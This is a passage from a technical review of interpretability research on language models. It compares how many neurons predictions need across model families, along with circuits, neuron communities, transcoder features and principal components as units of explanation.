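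In each of the four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These numbers are totals over all layers. The last column of the table is calculated from the others, since the families cover very different ranges of size.

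| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Total rise | Rise per doubling in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times | 58% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times | 49% |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times | 35% |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times | 18% |

The number also rose between two mixture-of-experts models in the Granite family, mostly because the larger one has more layers.

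Part of the rise may come from how the study sets the limit. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so 2.9 percent allows them a smaller absolute increase. The limit is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3.0 and 0.058 for a model with a loss of 2.0. Still, a 20-fold rise is much larger than one would expect from the stricter limit alone. The counts may also be too high, because a strong activation doesn't always have a large effect. A method that ranked neurons by their effect on each prediction might need fewer.

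inneratom-ai also points out that the figure of 7.8 percent for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B leaves out the shared expert, an MLP block that processes every token whatever the router chooses. Tigges and colleagues left this block untouched. If one counts its neurons, their rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together is more efficient, and the model then needs about 12 percent. These percentages imply that the shared expert has about 500 neurons per layer, so 12 percent is about 550 neurons, compared with the 320 in the original figure.

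The router sorts tokens before they reach the experts, so a description of a neuron such as "fires on chemical formulas" may be true only of the tokens that reach that neuron's expert. An account of the layer therefore also has to explain why the router sends those tokens there.

### What it takes to explain one prediction

The two studies are compatible because most neurons may have short, fairly accurate descriptions while a single prediction involves too many neurons for anyone to read about. At five seconds per description, it would take about 400 hours to read the descriptions of the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token. If 5 percent of those neurons were firing in a rare mode, the main description would be wrong for about 14,300 of them. The descriptions also wouldn't explain how the neurons work together.

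However, these counts apply when the goal is to keep all of a model's predictions nearly unchanged. Researchers usually ask a narrower question, such as why the model chose "are" over "is". Arora and colleagues studied this question in Llama-3.1-8B by looking for circuits, which are sets of units and connections that together produce a behavior. They used sentences with a singular or plural subject, such as "The parents". Some had a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence types, they chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 other pairs.

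They measured the score of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one, which we can call $m$. To test a circuit $C$, they set every unit outside it to its average activation over the sentences and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m(M)$ is the difference in the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ is the difference with all units set to their averages. A second measure, completeness, is calculated with only the units in the circuit set to their averages. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

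For example, suppose the difference is 4 in the full model and 0 with everything averaged. If the circuit alone gives 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. If the rest of the model gives 0.2, completeness is 0.05, which means little of the behavior lies outside the circuit. A circuit of about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons had nearly perfect scores on both measures.

Apart from the difference in models, this number is so much smaller than those in the 23-model study for two reasons. Averages keep whatever the sentences have in common, so the rest of the model can still indicate that a verb should come next, and the circuit explains only the choice between singular and plural. Arora and colleagues also chose neurons by their estimated effect on that choice, which excludes neurons that fire strongly for other reasons.

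Even a small set of neurons can have many connections. Arora and colleagues ranked the connections between the 1,000 most important neurons and needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80 percent. That is too many for a person to check one by one, though a person could read 200 descriptions in an afternoon.

They then traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method found 257 important neurons. They picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state.

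This is strong evidence that the model works out the state before it names the capital. But the 23 neurons are 9 percent of the circuit, and Arora and colleagues picked them partly because they were easy to understand. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they see grouping neurons as a way to reduce the work.

### Groups that many predictions share

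An account of a layer would be much shorter if the same groups of neurons appeared in many predictions. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for such groups in Llama-3.1-8B without deciding in advance what the groups should do. For each of 10 million prompts, they used gradients to find the five neurons in each layer that most affected the next token. Neurons that appeared together far more often than expected by chance became candidates for the same group, which they call a community.

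They tested each community on new prompts in three ways. Removing the community had to change the prediction substantially. Removing all the neurons in its layers except a few "always on" neurons, which rank among the most important for more than 20 percent of prompts, also had to change it. Removing everything in those layers except the community and the always-on neurons had to leave the prediction nearly the same. The second test matters because if the layers contributed nothing to a prediction, any group of neurons would seem to be enough.

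One community of six neurons in six layers makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". The six layers have 86,016 neurons in total. Shilov and colleagues measured changes in the model's predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero if the predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. On random prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping the six, along with four always-on neurons, gave 0.053.

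Removing any one of the six neurons made almost no difference. The strongest could recover most of the behavior alone, but the others compensated when it was removed. An account that included only neurons with a visible effect when removed one at a time would leave out the whole community. Other communities have less redundancy. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

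With communities of up to 128 neurons, Shilov and colleagues could explain the contribution of at least one layer for 10.3 percent of new prompts, compared with 3 percent for a random baseline. For 3.3 percent of prompts, one community explained at least 12 layers. The other layers worked normally in all these cases, so the account covers only part of the prediction even for prompts counted as explained.

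The communities were also spread unevenly across types of behavior. Common phrases such as "make up" accounted for 42.3 percent of the communities that a language model classified. Grammar accounted for only 2.9 percent of these communities but 15.3 percent of the prompts that they explained. The number of communities is therefore a poor measure of how much of the model's behavior they cover.

The real share of predictions that depend on small groups could be higher than 10.3 percent. Shilov and colleagues looked only at the last token of each prompt, so they would miss groups that work across several positions. Their method also assigns each neuron to only one group at a time, and they may not have had enough examples of rarer behaviors.

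Full coverage of a large model is therefore a distant goal, and some researchers now put less effort into it. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding models by splitting them into interpretable components. In December 2026, it announced that it was concentrating more on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so researchers need to look for problems in the activations. Another is that researchers need to find out why models misbehaved in particular cases. They can do both without explaining every neuron.

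### Neurons or learned features

The number of things to explain also depends on whether the unit is a neuron or a feature. In 2023, researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features. One of the neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A human evaluator who didn't know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. Results like this persuaded many researchers to stop studying neurons directly.

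Those ratings are still evidence about that small model, but they didn't test which unit gives the shorter account of a behavior. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons of circuits often used the MLP block's output, whose coordinates have no special status, instead of the neuron activations inside the block. In their tests, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. With a better way of estimating each unit's effect, circuits of neurons became about as small and faithful as circuits of autoencoder features.

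The ratings also can't show whether a feature belongs to the model. Heap and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on random networks can produce features whose descriptions score about as well as those from trained networks, so a readable feature may reflect the text or the autoencoder's training.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested this more directly in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to reproduce an MLP block's output from the block's input. Across 13 transcoders, they found that many features were near-copies of single neurons, with almost the same input and output directions. In the later layers of the largest Gemma 3 model, these copies made up 37.1 percent of the features and 82.8 percent of all feature activations.

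Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders from different random starting points. If a feature reflects something in the model, it should appear in both. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, 9,800 of 32,000 features appeared in both, and 7,600 of these were copies of neurons. When each transcoder had a million features, 22,000 appeared in both, which is close to the 20,480 poles in the layer. They conclude that making transcoders larger reveals few new stable features.

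Their numbers are also consistent with some stable features being real structure that several neurons carry together. In the largest transcoders, only 10,500 of the 22,000 stable features were copies of neurons. The other 11,500 recurred without matching a neuron, compared with 2,200 in the smallest transcoders.

Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons and trained a simple correction for the loss of the others. This also preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, even though the transcoders reproduced the layer's output more accurately. Some of what transcoders learn to reproduce must therefore have little effect on predictions.

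Learned features have a clear advantage over neurons for specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the feature or neuron that best distinguished the phrase and looked at the text that activated it most. The transcoder feature fired on the right phrase in 75.6 percent of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons. Neurons in a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more of them, did so in 20.1 percent. Learned features were also easier to interpret than neurons across their whole range of activations, though neurons did about as well at their strongest activations.

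In another case, Gemma 3 4B used three mixed neurons to represent the color when translating the Russian word for "red". Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons gave a cleaner signal for the color. Such a feature may be more useful than the neurons for finding a particular concept, even if a second transcoder would divide the layer differently.

### Principal components and the choice of unit

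Principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, are quick to calculate. The first $k$ of them capture more of the variation than any other $k$ directions, so they can describe a layer's activity compactly when most of the variation lies in a few directions.

But principal components can also make clean neurons look mixed. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 10 on French and another has an activation of 10 on computer code. Each fires on 1 percent of tokens and is otherwise at 0. Each neuron's variance is 0.99, and because they never fire together, their covariance is −0.01. The first principal component is then proportional to $(1,-1)$, which is positive for French and negative for code. The second is proportional to $(1,1)$ and responds equally to both. Both components mix French and code only because principal components depend on variance and must be at right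 angles.

A component can also capture a lot of variation between texts without affecting the next word, and a direction that varies little can determine whether the model predicts "is" or "are".

The table shows when each unit is the better choice. It includes trained classifiers because Shone and Dunlap found that these classifiers usually detect harmful text better than neurons do.

| Unit | When to use it | Main risk |
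|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | To explain how strong activations affect a prediction, especially in middle and late layers | Missing rare phrases, weak activations and concepts shared by several neurons |
| Small groups of neurons | To explain a behavior that recurs in many texts or survives the loss of any one neuron | No known group explains most predictions |
| Learned features | To find specific concepts that have no neuron of their own | The feature may not recur in another training run or affect the output |
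| Principal components | To summarize how a whole layer varies or to compress its activations | Unrelated concepts may share a component |
| Trained classifiers | To detect a known property when labeled examples are available | Accurate detection doesn't show how the model uses the property |
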